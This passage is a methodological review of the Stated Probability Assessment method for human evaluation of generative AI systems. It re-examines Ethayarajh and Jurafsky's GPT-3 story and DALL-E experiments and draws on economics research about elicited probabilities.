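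People often defend the axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may be worse than just winning nothing, and if the two count as different outcomes, the preferences no longer conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that this defence can excuse any violation, so that the theory no longer rules anything out. The defence also helps little in a rating study, because participants rate each translation without knowing whether the system's other translations need checking.

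A simpler problem with the usual rating form is that participants cannot rate an offensive output below 1 on its scale from 1 to 5. If 2% of a system's outputs are offensive, they lower its average rating by at most 0.08. Giving offensive outputs a very low utility would answer most of the objection to expected utility, but the form does not let participants do this.

### Failures that few participants see

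With SPA, a participant can treat a single offensive output as decisive, but only if they see one. If 1% of a system's outputs are offensive and each participant reads five, about 95 out of 100 participants will see none. Even if the other five lowered their answers from 70 to 0, the average would fall by only 3.5 points.

People also tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from examples. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) describes a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds took the certain loss, while most who learned the odds by drawing samples took the gamble. Across many such experiments with outcomes of 5% probability or less, people's choices differed by an average of 13.3 percentage points between the two ways of learning. *Rare and extreme outcomes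 in risky choice* found that the effect was weaker when the rare outcome was also extreme, as an offensive answer would be.

A researcher can separately check a large number of outputs for serious failures and tell participants how common the failures are. This solves the problem of small samples, but Hertwig and Wulff report that people who read about a rare event tend to give it more weight than its probability justifies. The researcher should therefore report the failure rate itself as well as its effect on participants' answers.

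### What the average probability means

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define the probability that a population prefers X to Y as

P[X ≻ Y] = ∫ P[X ≻ᵢ Y] p(≻ᵢ) d≻ᵢ.

Here P[X ≻ᵢ Y] is the probability that person i prefers X, and p(≻ᵢ) is how common that person's preferences are in the population. The integral is an average over everyone. If three quarters of the population would answer 80% and the rest 40%, the result is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. A researcher estimates this average by averaging the participants' answers. The population leans towards X if the result is above 50% and towards Y if it is below. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky regard the answers as comparable between people because they all lie between 0 and 100%, though this is open to dispute.

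The method assumes that people's answers are unbiased. Someone whose true probability is 70% may answer 60% one time and 80% another, but the errors must average out to zero. It also assumes that the chances of preferring X and preferring Y add up to 100%, and that a person is indifferent exactly when both are 50%.

The instructions in Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's study did not quite fit the second assumption, because they defined 0 as certainty that a writer was "no better". Someone certain that two writers are equally good should answer 0 under these instructions but 50 under the theory. It would be safer to reserve 0 for certainty that the other system is better, and to tell participants that 50 means either "equally good" or "no idea".

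A participant may also find X funnier and Y more accurate, and have no view on which matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many philosophers consider it rational to find two options incomparable in this way. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that SPA does not require complete preferences, but SPA gives such a participant no suitable answer. The researcher will probably record a 50, and cannot tell it apart from a 50 given out of indifference or ignorance.

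### Why reading more makes a participant a new agent

A participant's probability changes as they read more outputs, although the theory treats it as fixed. A participant who has seen no outputs should answer 50. After reading a few, they might answer 70, and after reading everything the systems could produce, they would answer 100 or 0 unless they were indifferent.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky resolve this by treating a participant whose probability changes as a new agent, the economist's term for someone who makes choices. An agent is a particular person who has read a particular number of outputs. A study in which everyone reads five outputs per system therefore estimates what the population would think after reading five. A second study that uses fifty can get a more extreme average without necessarily contradicting the first.

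Suppose a participant calls X better if its output is better for more than half of all prompts, and at first considers every possible share of prompts equally likely. The participant then finds X's output better for 60% of the prompts they read.

| Prompts read | X better | Chance that X is the better system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 66% |
| 50 | 30 | 92% |
| 500 | 300 | Over 99.9% |

X's win rate is 60% throughout, so the participant's growing certainty doesn't mean that X has a bigger advantage. The participant's stated probability is easy to confuse with the win rate because researchers describe both as the probability that people prefer X. In *Active Evaluation* (2022), for instance, the "preference probability" is a win rate, the chance that people prefer a text from one system to a text from another. A stated probability of 66% doesn't mean the same thing as a win rate of 66%, and it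 is hard to interpret without knowing how many outputs the participants read.

### Running the study

The researcher first recruits participants from the population whose preferences the study is about, such as teenagers for a homework helper. Each person should answer only once. Researchers often have a few skilled people judge most of the outputs, but ten people who answer ten times each provide much less information about a population than 100 people who answer once each.

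Next, the researcher draws m prompts at random for each participant and shows them one output from each system for every prompt. Both systems get the same prompts because otherwise one might get easier ones. Different participants should get different prompts, so that 50 people reading five each cover 250 prompts. If they all read the same five, the result may depend on peculiarities of those five, and a standard significance test would not reveal this. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky used five prompts per person and recommend at least four. Using fewer makes participants less sure and the study less likely to detect a difference, while each participant costs more if they read more prompts.

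The researcher gives the outputs neutral labels, such as "writer A", so that participants don't judge the systems by reputation. The researcher then explains what counts as good and asks for the percent chance that X is better than Y, based on what the participant has read. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also told participants that they did not expect them to be totally certain after reading five samples, as they might after 5,000, to make it clear that an answer such as 60 is acceptable.

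The researcher can also ask how probable it is that Y is better than X, and exclude anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%. The extra 10 points allow for imprecise answers, so 80 and 25 would pass, but 80 and 50 would not. If participants compare several pairs of systems, failing on one pair is enough to exclude them. Someone who picks both numbers at random has about a 40% chance of failing on one pair, and an 87% chance of failing at least once on four pairs.

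The rule does not exclude people whose answers add up to too little, such as 20 and 20, although these contradict the second assumption just as much. A researcher could add a lower limit, and should set both limits before seeing the results. The reverse question can also cancel out a person's tendency to answer too high. If someone's true probabilities are 70 and 30 but they answer 5 points too high each time, they will say 75 and 35. Subtracting the second answer from 100 gives 65, and the average of 75 and 65 is 70. If there is time for only one question, the researcher can do something similar across the group by naming X first for half of the participants and Y first for the others.

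Finally, the researcher averages the answers and uses a two-sided t-test to compare the average with 50%, which represents indifference. The test is two-sided because either system may be better.

A study that compares several pairs of systems needs to correct for the number of tests. If the two systems in each of five pairs are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one test gives a p-value below 0.05 is about 23%. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.009, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first result is significant, because 0.009 is below 0.05/3 (about 0.017) but 0.03 is above 0.05/2 (0.025), so the procedure stops there.

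### An example with ten answers

Suppose ten participants read five outputs from each system and give these chances that X is better:

80, 70, 60, 75, 50, 90, 40, 65, 55, 70.

The mean is 65.5 and the standard deviation is 14.8. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 10 gives a standard error of 4.68, so

t = (65.5 − 50) / 4.68 = 3.3.

With ten participants, this gives a p-value of about 0.009. The 95% confidence interval for the population's average is about 55% to 76%.

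If the population's average were exactly 50% and the test's other assumptions held, about 0.9% of such studies would produce an average at least this far from 50% in either direction. This is fairly strong evidence that people like these participants, after reading five outputs from each system, lean towards X on average. If this p-value of about 0.009 were the smallest among five comparisons, it would be just below the Holm–Bonferroni limit of 0.01, but with six comparisons it would be above the limit of 0.0083.

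The 65.5% is the average probability participants gave that X is better. The p-value of 0.9% describes how unusual that average would be if the population had no preference. It is not the probability that the systems are equally good, so it doesn't give X a 99.1% chance of being better. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that such misunderstandings are common even among people with advanced statistical training. The risk of confusion is greater in an SPA study because the participants' answers are also probabilities.

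Eight of the ten participants gave X more than a 50% chance, one gave exactly 50% and one gave less, so the average of 65.5% is not the share of people who prefer X. An average of 60% could come from 100 people who all lean slightly towards X, or from 60 who are certain that X is better and 40 who are certain that Y is. Researchers should therefore show the individual answers as well as the average.

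The p-value also depends on assumptions unrelated to the systems. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a small p-value may mean that one of these assumptions is false, even if there is no real difference. Suppose that all ten participants gave an extra 10 points to whichever system came first in the question, and that X always came first. Without this bias, the average would be 55.5 and the p-value about 0.27.

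A large p-value would not show that the systems are equally good. If the ten answers had averaged 55% with the same spread, the p-value would be about 0.31, but the confidence interval would run from 44% to 66%. The data would be compatible with no preference, a slight preference for Y or a clear preference for X.

### Strength, understanding and separate qualities

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that SPA doesn't measure how much better a system is. Participants may be certain that a new system is better even if the improvement is too small to justify the cost of replacing the old one. They accept this limit because participants in tasks such as story writing don't agree on the best and worst outputs. A single participant can still rate the strength of their own preferences on a continuous scale.

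SPA also depends on participants understanding probability and reading the outputs. Careless answers, a problem in any study, are harder to detect when there is no correct answer to compare them with. Researchers can identify people who contradict themselves by asking the reverse question, but someone who reads nothing and answers 50 to both questions will not be detected this way.

The third limit is that there is no simple way to combine answers about different qualities. Suppose a participant gives X a 70% chance of being more coherent and a 70% chance of being more factual. If the two were independent, the chance that X is better in both respects would be 49%. If we don't know how they are related, we can only say that this chance is between 40% and 70%. Even with the exact figure, we would not know which system is better overall when X is more coherent and Y is more factual. Researchers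 who use ratings often average the scores across qualities, which gives every quality equal importance. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend asking a separate question about overall preference, so that participants decide how much each quality matters.

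## What the tests of the probability question found

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky published two experiments along with SPA. In the first, 90 people judged story writers both by stating probabilities and by giving ratings from 1 to 5, and SPA matched the researchers' expectations more often than the ratings did. The second compared images using only stated probabilities. The first experiment is the only direct comparison of the two methods, so the case for preferring SPA depends heavily on whether that experiment was fair.

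### Five writers and 25 stories

The researchers recruited 100 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each of them $5 for about 20 minutes. They excluded ten who were not native English speakers or took part more than once. Each of the other 90 received five random prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas from Reddit, and read five stories for each. Four of the stories came from versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci from smallest to largest, and the fifth came from a person. Participants knew that some of the writers were AI systems, but not which ones.

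After reading, participants stated five probabilities, one for each pair of writers in the table below. They then rated the first story by each writer from 1 to 5. The researchers expected each GPT-3 model to beat the next smaller one, human writers to beat ada, and participants to have no preference between human writers and davinci.

| Comparison | Expected result | Average stated probability that the first is better | First writer's lead in average rating |
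|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and human writers | Human writers better | 42.0% (0.10) | −0.822 (0.01) |
| Babbage and ada | Babbage better | 68.8% (0.01) | 0.644 (0.01) |
| Curie and babbage | Curie better | 63.0% (0.01) | 0.322 (not significant) |
| Davinci and curie | Davinci better | 57.5% (0.01) | 0.244 (not significant) |
| Human writers and davinci | No preference | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.389 (0.10) |

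The brackets give the strictest significance level (0.10, 0.05 or 0.01) that each result passed after the Holm–Bonferroni correction. SPA matched all five expectations, and the average ratings matched two. In two of the other three, the ratings differed in the expected direction but not significantly. In the third, participants rated davinci's stories above the human ones.

All four models are far weaker than the systems of 2026, so their ranking no longer matters in itself. The experiment is still useful as evidence about the two methods.

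### Four to three at the usual significance level

The score of five to two depends on using the 0.10 level. At the more common 0.05 level, the score is four to three. SPA has one match fewer because it no longer shows that human writers are better than ada. The ratings have one more because they no longer show a preference for davinci over human writers, and the researchers expected no preference. The score is also four to three at the 0.01 level.

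Counting a non-significant result as a success is also questionable, since a study with hardly any participants would get one almost every time. SPA's 54.4% for human writers against davinci is compatible with no preference, but also with a clear lean towards human writers. The result was not significant at the 0.10 level, so its standard error must have been at least 2.6 points, and its 95% confidence interval must have run at least from 49% to 60%.

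For ada and human writers, the ratings gave stronger evidence than the probability question did. If human writers are about as good as davinci, this should have been the easiest of the five comparisons. Yet participants gave human writers only a 58% chance of being better than ada, while they gave babbage a 69% chance. The significance levels imply that participants also disagreed more about ada and human writers, with a standard deviation of at least 33 points, compared with at most 24 for davinci and curie.

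### Whether human writers and davinci were equally good

The expectation of no preference came from an experiment on a different question. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, had 780 people guess whether texts were written by a human or a machine. For stories, participants were right 62% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, an older model, and 48% when it was GPT-3's davinci. Random guessing would give 50%. Because ada is not much larger than GPT-2, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky inferred that people should prefer human stories to ada's but be indifferent between human stories and davinci's.

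But a reader who can't tell which of two stories a machine wrote may still like one of them much better. Participants in the guessing experiment often relied on spelling, grammar and style, and they cited the same features both as signs of a human and as signs of a machine. The version of davinci they saw was also earlier than the one in the 2022 study.

Other ratings suggest that people may really have preferred davinci. *The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023) compared another GPT-3 model with human writers on the same collection of prompts. Crowdworkers gave GPT-3 higher average ratings on all five qualities, including 4.67 against 4.22 for coherence and 3.47 against 2.97 for interest. A second group, mostly doctoral students, judged different stories and also gave GPT-3 higher averages on all five, although two differences were not significant.

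Xie and colleagues cut the human stories to ten sentences, often removing the ending, and believe this lowered the ratings. The 2022 experiment had a similar problem. To stop participants from judging by length, the researchers shortened each human story until it was no longer than the longest machine story for that prompt. If the cuts made the human stories worse, the ratings correctly favoured davinci, and SPA missed a real difference. The two studies do not settle whether the ratings were right, because both used scales from 1 to 5, which could have distorted both sets of results in the same way. Xie and colleagues cite the 2022 paper's warning about such scales, but consider their results robust because the two groups agreed.

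The choice of participants may also matter. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, found that English teachers' ratings separated human stories from a model's, whereas crowdworkers' ratings did not, even after strict screening. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), teachers also clearly preferred human stories to GPT-2's, except in grammar. So ratings can detect the difference when the raters read carefully. Participants in the 2022 study had about 20 minutes for 25 stories and ten questions, or less than 50 seconds per story. But hasty reading alone cannot explain why SPA did better, since the same people gave both kinds of answer.

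The expectation that larger models write better has a firmer basis. Davinci was larger than the others and also had a later version number, but the later version gives no reason to expect it to be worse than curie.

### Five stories for one method and one for the other

Participants could draw on five stories by each writer when they stated probabilities, but they rated only one story by each. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted the same number of answers from each method and thought that rating all 25 stories would be too much work. But one story reveals less about a writer than five do, so the ratings were at a disadvantage unrelated to the scale.

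The published results allow a rough estimate of this disadvantage. The difference of 0.389 between davinci and human writers was significant after correction at the 0.10 level but not at the 0.05 level, which implies that its standard error was between 0.16 and 0.18. If the standard error was 0.17 for every pair, curie's lead over babbage was 1.9 standard errors and davinci's lead over curie was 1.4.

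Suppose participants had rated all five stories and the average differences had stayed the same. If the ratings varied only because of the particular stories, the standard error would shrink by a factor of √5, to 0.076. The two leads would be 4.2 and 3.2 standard errors, both significant at the 0.01 level.

Some of the variation must come from participants' lasting tastes, which more stories would not average out. If half of the variance came from this source, the standard error would be

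0.17 × √(0.5 + 0.5/5) = 0.13,

and the leads would be 2.4 and 1.9 standard errors. Both would still pass the corrected test at the 0.10 level that the researchers used. The ratings would then match four of the five expectations, missing only the doubtful one about human writers and davinci. The difference in exposure could therefore account for both of the leads that the ratings failed to confirm.

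### The claim that the rating tests had enough power

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reject low statistical power as an explanation for the rating tests' failure to detect differences. They calculated that with 90 participants, all their tests had power near 1 at the 0.001 level, assuming the true differences were as large as the observed ones. If so, the rating tests would almost certainly have detected real differences, so their failure would suggest that the ratings did not reflect participants' preferences.

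This calculation cannot be correct for the two non-significant leads. If the true difference equals the observed one, about half of repeated studies would find a larger difference and half a smaller one, so the power can exceed 50% only if the observed result is significant at the chosen level. A result that was not significant at the 0.10 level cannot have power near 1 at the stricter 0.001 level.

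To see how low the power was, suppose that the researchers applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction separately to the five rating tests. Three passed at the 0.10 level. The procedure compares the next p-value with 0.10/2 = 0.05, so both remaining p-values must have been above 0.05. This puts each observed lead at less than 1.96 standard errors. Significance at the 0.001 level requires 3.29. Even if the true lead were 1.96 standard errors, the chance of reaching 3.29 in a new study would be only

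1 − Φ(3.29 − 1.96) = 1 − Φ(1.33) ≈ 0.09,

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The power at the observed difference was thus at most about 9%.

The limit is similar under other interpretations of the correction. It is 12% if the correction covered all ten tests in the table together, and 17% if the researchers used the simpler Bonferroni method, which compares every p-value with 0.10/5 = 0.02. The claim also fails for SPA's own comparison of human writers with davinci, where the power was at most about 5%.

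Calculating power from an observed difference is a poor guide in any case, because the result only restates the p-value. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), which Jurafsky co-wrote, explains this and recommends choosing a difference in advance and calculating how often the study would detect it. With a standard error of 0.17, the 2022 ratings had about a 42% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.3 points at the 0.05 level, before any correction. The true lead would have to be nearly 0.5 points for an 80% chance.

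Such low power is common. Card and colleagues simulated the most common design at a 2019 language technology conference, which had three ratings for each of 100 outputs. With the variation they found in most datasets, this design was underpowered for differences smaller than a fifth of the scale's range, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The two leads that the ratings failed to confirm in the 2022 study were 0.32 and 0.24 points.

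Low precision may therefore still explain why the ratings did poorly. SPA produced clearer results from the same 90 people for these two pairs, but we can't tell from the experiment whether that was because the question was better or because participants had more stories to base their answers on.

### The same image generator with shuffled prompts

The second experiment had a firmer basis for saying which system was better. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky took 15 prompts from the website of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and shuffled the words of each, so that "ball on a chair" might become "chair on a ball". They treated DALL-E with the original prompts and DALL-E with the shuffled prompts as two systems. Participants judged how interesting, coherent and relevant to the original prompt the images were, so they could be expected to prefer the system given the original prompts.

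Each participant compared the two systems four times, seeing 1, 2, 4 or 8 images from each. The researchers labelled the systems with new letters each time, so that there seemed to be eight different systems. For each pair, participants answered the probability question in both directions. The researchers recruited 60 people and kept 29. As before, they excluded people who were not native speakers or took part more than once. They also excluded anyone whose two answers for any pair added up to more than 110%.

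The remaining participants preferred the original prompts in all four comparisons, whichever way round the question was asked, and every result was significant at the 0.01 level. Participants generally became more certain as they saw more images, but their certainty increased less from four images to eight than from two to four.

The exception was the comparison with one image from each system, where participants were surprisingly certain. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that people who have seen a single image fail to imagine how much a system's images vary, and therefore advise showing at least four. Someone who starts out thinking that a system is equally likely to win any share of prompts should be only 75% sure it is better after one win, 88% after two wins out of two and 97% after four out of four. With 29 participants, chance may also have contributed to the exception.

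This experiment shows that SPA can detect a large difference that nobody would dispute. It can't show that SPA is better than ratings, because the participants didn't rate anything.

### What excluding half the participants achieved

The averages favoured the original prompts even before the researchers excluded people who gave contradictory answers. After the exclusions, the preferences were stronger, and the average probabilities from the two versions of the question added up to about 100%. For example, if participants gave the original prompts an 80% chance of being better, they gave the shuffled ones about 20%.

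The rule itself produces part of this symmetry, because it removes many of the people whose two answers don't mirror each other. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that researchers cannot manipulate SPA by changing the order of the systems in the question. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes only from people the rule kept, and finding no significant difference among 29 people doesn't rule out a moderate one.

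The researchers paid $3 per recruit, so the exclusions also raised the cost of each person they kept to about $6.20. At the same rate of loss, a study that needs 90 usable participants would have to recruit about 186. Cutting the sample from 60 people to 29 would make the standard error 44% larger if the spread of answers stayed the same, although stronger preferences can compensate for this.

More seriously, the remaining people may not represent the population. Those who handle percentages consistently may differ from others in education or in what they want from an AI system. This hardly matters when one system draws the wrong picture, but it could change the result when both systems write good stories. The researchers did not report how many people each rule excluded, so we don't know how often participants contradicted themselves. A study that uses this filter should report the results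 with and without it.

### Reluctance to answer below 50

People who failed the filter were more willing to give the better system a chance above 50% than to give the worse one a chance below 50%. This tendency could have affected the story experiment, in which the researchers asked each question in only one direction and did not exclude people for contradictory answers. All three questions about neighbouring GPT-3 models named the larger one first, so participants who tend to answer too high would appear to prefer the larger model.

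The question about ada and human writers named ada first, so the same tendency would have weakened the expected result and would help explain why human writers did so poorly against ada. If participants' answers were 5 points too high on average, correcting for this would raise human writers' chance of being better than ada from 58% to 63%. It would also lower davinci's chance of being better than curie from 57.5% to 52.5%, which might not be significant. The 5 points are only an illustration, because nobody asked the questions in reverse.

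Two other features of the study could have influenced the answers. Ada was always writer A and davinci always writer D, so a habit of favouring later letters would look like a preference for larger models in both the ratings and the stated probabilities. The instructions warned participants that the researchers would reject their work if their answers were "unusually different from other survey respondents". This may discourage careless answers, but it also gives people a reason to guess what others will say, and SPA assumes that they report their own views.

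### No known replication

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky hoped that researchers would use SPA to re-examine earlier conclusions about text-generating systems. As of December 2026, searches for the method by name and by description found no replication of either experiment and no later study that used SPA with human participants, though they could have missed a study that describes the method in other words. SPA also stands for soft pairwise accuracy, which *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation* (2024) introduced to score automatic measures of translation quality against human judgements.

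Two later papers use similar questions to compare individual answers. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), AI judges give the probability that one answer is better than another. In *Beyond the Binary* (2024), annotators compare two answers and estimate how many of ten users would prefer each. Neither paper tests whether people can judge whole systems after reading a few outputs.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

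A fair comparison would give every participant the same number of outputs and assign each person at random to just one method, so that answers under one method don't influence answers under another. One group would rate every output, a second would choose the better output for each prompt, and a third would state the probability that one system is better. The comparison would also randomise the labels, the positions on the page and the order of the systems in the question.

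The experiment would need a criterion that doesn't depend on any of the three methods. The researchers could take one system and make worse copies of it by scrambling the sentences in 10%, 20% or 40% of its stories. Almost nobody would have a reason to prefer a copy to the original, whether they cared about the average story or the worst one. Some comparisons should use two identical systems, to show how often each method finds a difference that does not exist. The best method would identify the original most often for the same rate of false alarms and the same amount of participants' time. The differences would not be easy to detect, because if each person read five stories from the copy with 10% of its stories scrambled, only 41% of participants would see a scrambled one.

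This design would measure how sensitive the methods are, but it would not test the main argument for SPA, which concerns systems that are better on some prompts and worse on others. For such systems, the researchers could recruit a separate group, have them read the same number of outputs, and ask each person to choose which system will write the next story they read. They could then check which method best predicts these choices.

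## Whether stated probabilities can be averaged across people

Averaging participants' answers only makes sense if a 70 from one person means the same as a 70 from another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call stated probabilities "inherently comparable" because everyone's answer lies between 0 and 1. A shared range is not sufficient, because people use a slider from 0 to 100 differently even though its endpoints are the same for everyone.

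Unlike ratings, probabilities have a meaning outside the questionnaire. Someone who gives X a 70% chance of being better should consider this as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 70 red balls and 30 white ones. A person's utilities would mean the same if they were all halved, but halving their probabilities would change their predictions. In principle, 70% therefore means the same thing whoever states it, but in practice this depends on whether people use the numbers in the same way, which economists have studied since the 1960s.

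### Probabilities instead of buying plans

American surveys used to ask households whether they intended to buy a car, and forecasters tried to predict sales from the answers. Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, argued that a "yes" or "no" was an implicit judgement of probability. Households that answered "no" made most of the purchases, and a survey of intentions could not detect a change in those households' likelihood of buying.

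In July 1964, the US Census Bureau selected about 800 households that had answered its usual survey of intentions and asked them for probabilities as well. Respondents chose one of eleven steps, from "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" to "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)". Interviewers returned in January 1965 to find out what the households had bought.

Households' stated probabilities of buying a car explained about twice as much of the variation in purchases as their stated intentions did. Among households that gave the same probability, those that had said they intended to buy a car were no more likely to buy one than those that had not. About 10% of the sample had answered "don't know" when asked about their intentions, but all of them gave a probability.

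But the average probability of buying a car within six months was too low. It was 12%, and 17% of the households bought one. Juster points out that strikes had made new cars scarce, which should have pushed purchases below the forecast. In an earlier trial with 192 households from a Detroit suburb, the average probability was 17% and the purchase rate was 22%.

Juster's average is a forecast of the share of households that will buy, and a researcher can check it later. If the chances of 100 households average 12%, the expected number of purchases is 12, however much the chances vary among households.

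### Converting probabilities into strength of preference

Economists also ask people to choose between imaginary products. *Alternative Models of Preference Heterogeneity for Elicited Choice Probabilities* (Kettlewell, Walker and Yoo, 2024) describes Charles Manski's 1999 argument for asking people for probabilities instead. A short description of two cars leaves out things that matter to a buyer, such as the resale price. Someone who has to choose must guess the missing details, but giving a probability lets them express their uncertainty. A participant who has read five stories from each system also has incomplete information.

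Blass, Lach and Manski (2008), in *Using Elicited Choice Probabilities to Estimate Random Utility Models*, put this into practice in a study of how much people in Israel value a reliable electricity supply. They did not average the probabilities directly. Their method converts each answer into log-odds and relates these to the differences between the two options:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b·(difference in quality) − c·(difference in price) + e.

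Here p is the person's stated chance of choosing the second option, b is how much people value quality on average, c is how much they dislike paying, and e is the person's departure from the average.

Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the researcher has to replace them with something like 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of replacement can strongly affect the mean. Suppose five people answer 50%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 100%. If the researcher replaces 100% with 99.9%, the mean of the log-odds corresponds to a probability of 85%, but with 99.99% it corresponds to 90%. The median is 60% in both cases. Blass and colleagues therefore recommend an estimator that minimises the sum of absolute errors instead of squared errors. When there are no features to compare, this estimator gives the median.

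In this model, log-odds measure the strength of a preference relative to the person's uncertainty. If two people value an improvement equally but one is twice as unsure about the missing details, their log-odds might be 2 and 1, which correspond to answers of 88% and 73%. Kettlewell and colleagues point out that the median-based method does not allow for such differences in uncertainty. When they allowed for them in a model of their own data, a single extra parameter raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from 653 to 763, a very large improvement.

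The result suggests that some people give more extreme answers than others, even after allowing for differences in taste. But being more certain and merely preferring extreme numbers have the same effect on this part of the model, so, as with Ann, Ben and Cara's ratings, we cannot tell from the answers alone which explanation is correct.

### Assigning people at random to choices or probabilities

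Kettlewell and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of question lead to the same conclusions. In 2017, members of an Australian marketing panel each saw eight pairs of cars that differed in price, size, fuel type, running costs, emissions, range and how easy they were to refuel or recharge. The researchers randomly assigned 525 people to choose a car from each pair and 202 to state the chance that they would choose each car.

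About 80% of the probabilities were strictly between 0 and 100, so most people expressed some doubt. The researchers then fitted the same kind of model to both sets of answers, allowing tastes to vary between people, and estimated what each improvement was worth to the average buyer.

| Improvement | Value estimated from choices (Australian dollars) | Value estimated from probabilities (Australian dollars) |
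|---|---|---|
| Fuel cost lower by $1 per 100 km | 1,680 | 1,860 |
| Recharging faster by one hour | 2,810 | 2,290 |
| Range longer by 100 km | 2,680 | 2,190 |
| Fuel available at 10% more stations | 1,950 | 1,950 |
| Emissions lower by 10% of an average car's | 970 | 1,430 |
| Medium size instead of small | 7,840 | 4,000 |

The columns agree in direction, and each difference between them is smaller than its standard error. They differ most on size, where the value from choices was clearly above zero and the value from probabilities was not. Two earlier studies that assigned people at random also found broadly similar preferences, with some differences in magnitude.

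Kettlewell and colleagues think that the differences often favour probabilities. They report that only the probabilities revealed a dislike of cars that run on liquid petroleum gas, which have since become less popular, but one of their four main models of the choices shows the same dislike. Their better argument is that they could fit complex models to the probabilities from 202 people, whereas they had to simplify the models for the choices from 525 people. A probability therefore seems to contain more information than a choice.

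Under a method with weaker assumptions, the two sets of answers conflicted on all five alternative fuels. The average estimates were positive for probabilities and negative for choices, and many were implausibly large. Nobody checked which cars the participants later bought, so we do not know which group's answers better matched what they bought.

### Whether a car is bought and whether a system is better

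Economists ask people what they would do, and can sometimes check whether they did it. People are well calibrated if the things they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Juster compared stated probabilities with purchases and found that the probabilities were about five points too low on average.

In SPA, participants state how probable it is that X is better than Y, and no later event settles whether X is better. Researchers therefore have nothing like a purchase rate to show that the answers are, say, five points too high. Asking the question in both directions can reveal a tendency to answer too high, but it does not show whether people who answer 90 should have answered 70.

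A researcher could make the answers checkable by asking participants how likely they are to choose X over Y for the next story, and then offering them that choice. The researcher could then see whether people who answered around 70% chose X about 70% of the time, and whether this differed between groups. This would measure something slightly different from the probability that X is better, since a person might choose the worse system out of curiosity. It would also require many participants, because a single choice is little evidence of whether an answer of 70% was right.

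### How people round their answers

*Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) examines the largest body of evidence on how people use a percent scale, which comes from the Health and Retirement Study. In that study, older Americans regularly estimate the chance of events such as living to 75, losing a job or leaving an inheritance. The paper compares each person's answers in seven surveys from 2002 to 2014, each with 22 to 38 of these questions.

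Most answers were multiples of 5 or 10. About half of the respondents rounded less near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the opposite. People with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded less. Respondents in their fifties and those aged 80 or over rounded more than those in their sixties and seventies. The same person might round differently on questions about health than on questions about money.

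Rounding to the nearest 10 shifts the average by at most 5 points, and usually by much less because the errors partly cancel. Coarser rounding can hide a preference completely. If all participants believe X has a 70% chance of being better but round to 0, 50 or 100, they will all answer 50.

Giustinelli and colleagues therefore replace each answer with a range that depends on how the person rounds. Suppose 40 participants answer 50 and 60 answer 70, for an average of 62. If the first group uses only 0, 50 and 100, their true beliefs could be from 25 to 75. If the second group rounds to the nearest 10, their true beliefs are between 65 and 75. The true average is then between 49 and 75, so rounding alone could have turned an almost even result into an apparent preference for X. But the researchers needed many answers from each person to infer how that person rounds, and an SPA study may collect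 only one.

### What an answer of 50 means

A 50 can also mean "I don't know". Giustinelli and colleagues mention earlier researchers who suspected that some people use it this way. Under SPA, 50 is the correct answer for someone with no idea, but these answers make the average harder to interpret. If 70% of participants average 70 and the other 30% answer 50 because they cannot tell, the overall average is 64, the same as if everyone had leaned slightly towards X and answered 64.

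The wording of the scale may affect how often this happens. In the Detroit trial, many households chose the middle step, labelled "about even chance (50-50)". The neighbouring labels were vague, such as "slightly better than even chance". Juster doubted that so many households really had a probability of exactly one half. In the main survey, every step had both a description and a number, the middle one became "fairly good possibility (5 in 10)", and answers no longer peaked there. The main survey also had a different sample and included practice questions, so the new labels may not fully explain the change.

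Some researchers avoid percentages altogether. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 people identify digits in images by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The researchers chose this format because psychologists have found people to be poorly calibrated when they give numerical estimates. They did not test percentages themselves, though, and the research they cite is less discouraging for SPA than for some other methods. People are very overconfident when they give a range that should contain an unknown number, but show little general overconfidence on questions with two possible answers, which are closer to what SPA asks.

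A separate "don't know" button would at least distinguish ignorance from indifference. The researcher could report how many people pressed it and calculate the average twice, once counting them as 50 and once leaving them out.

### Whether strong judgements predict other people's choices

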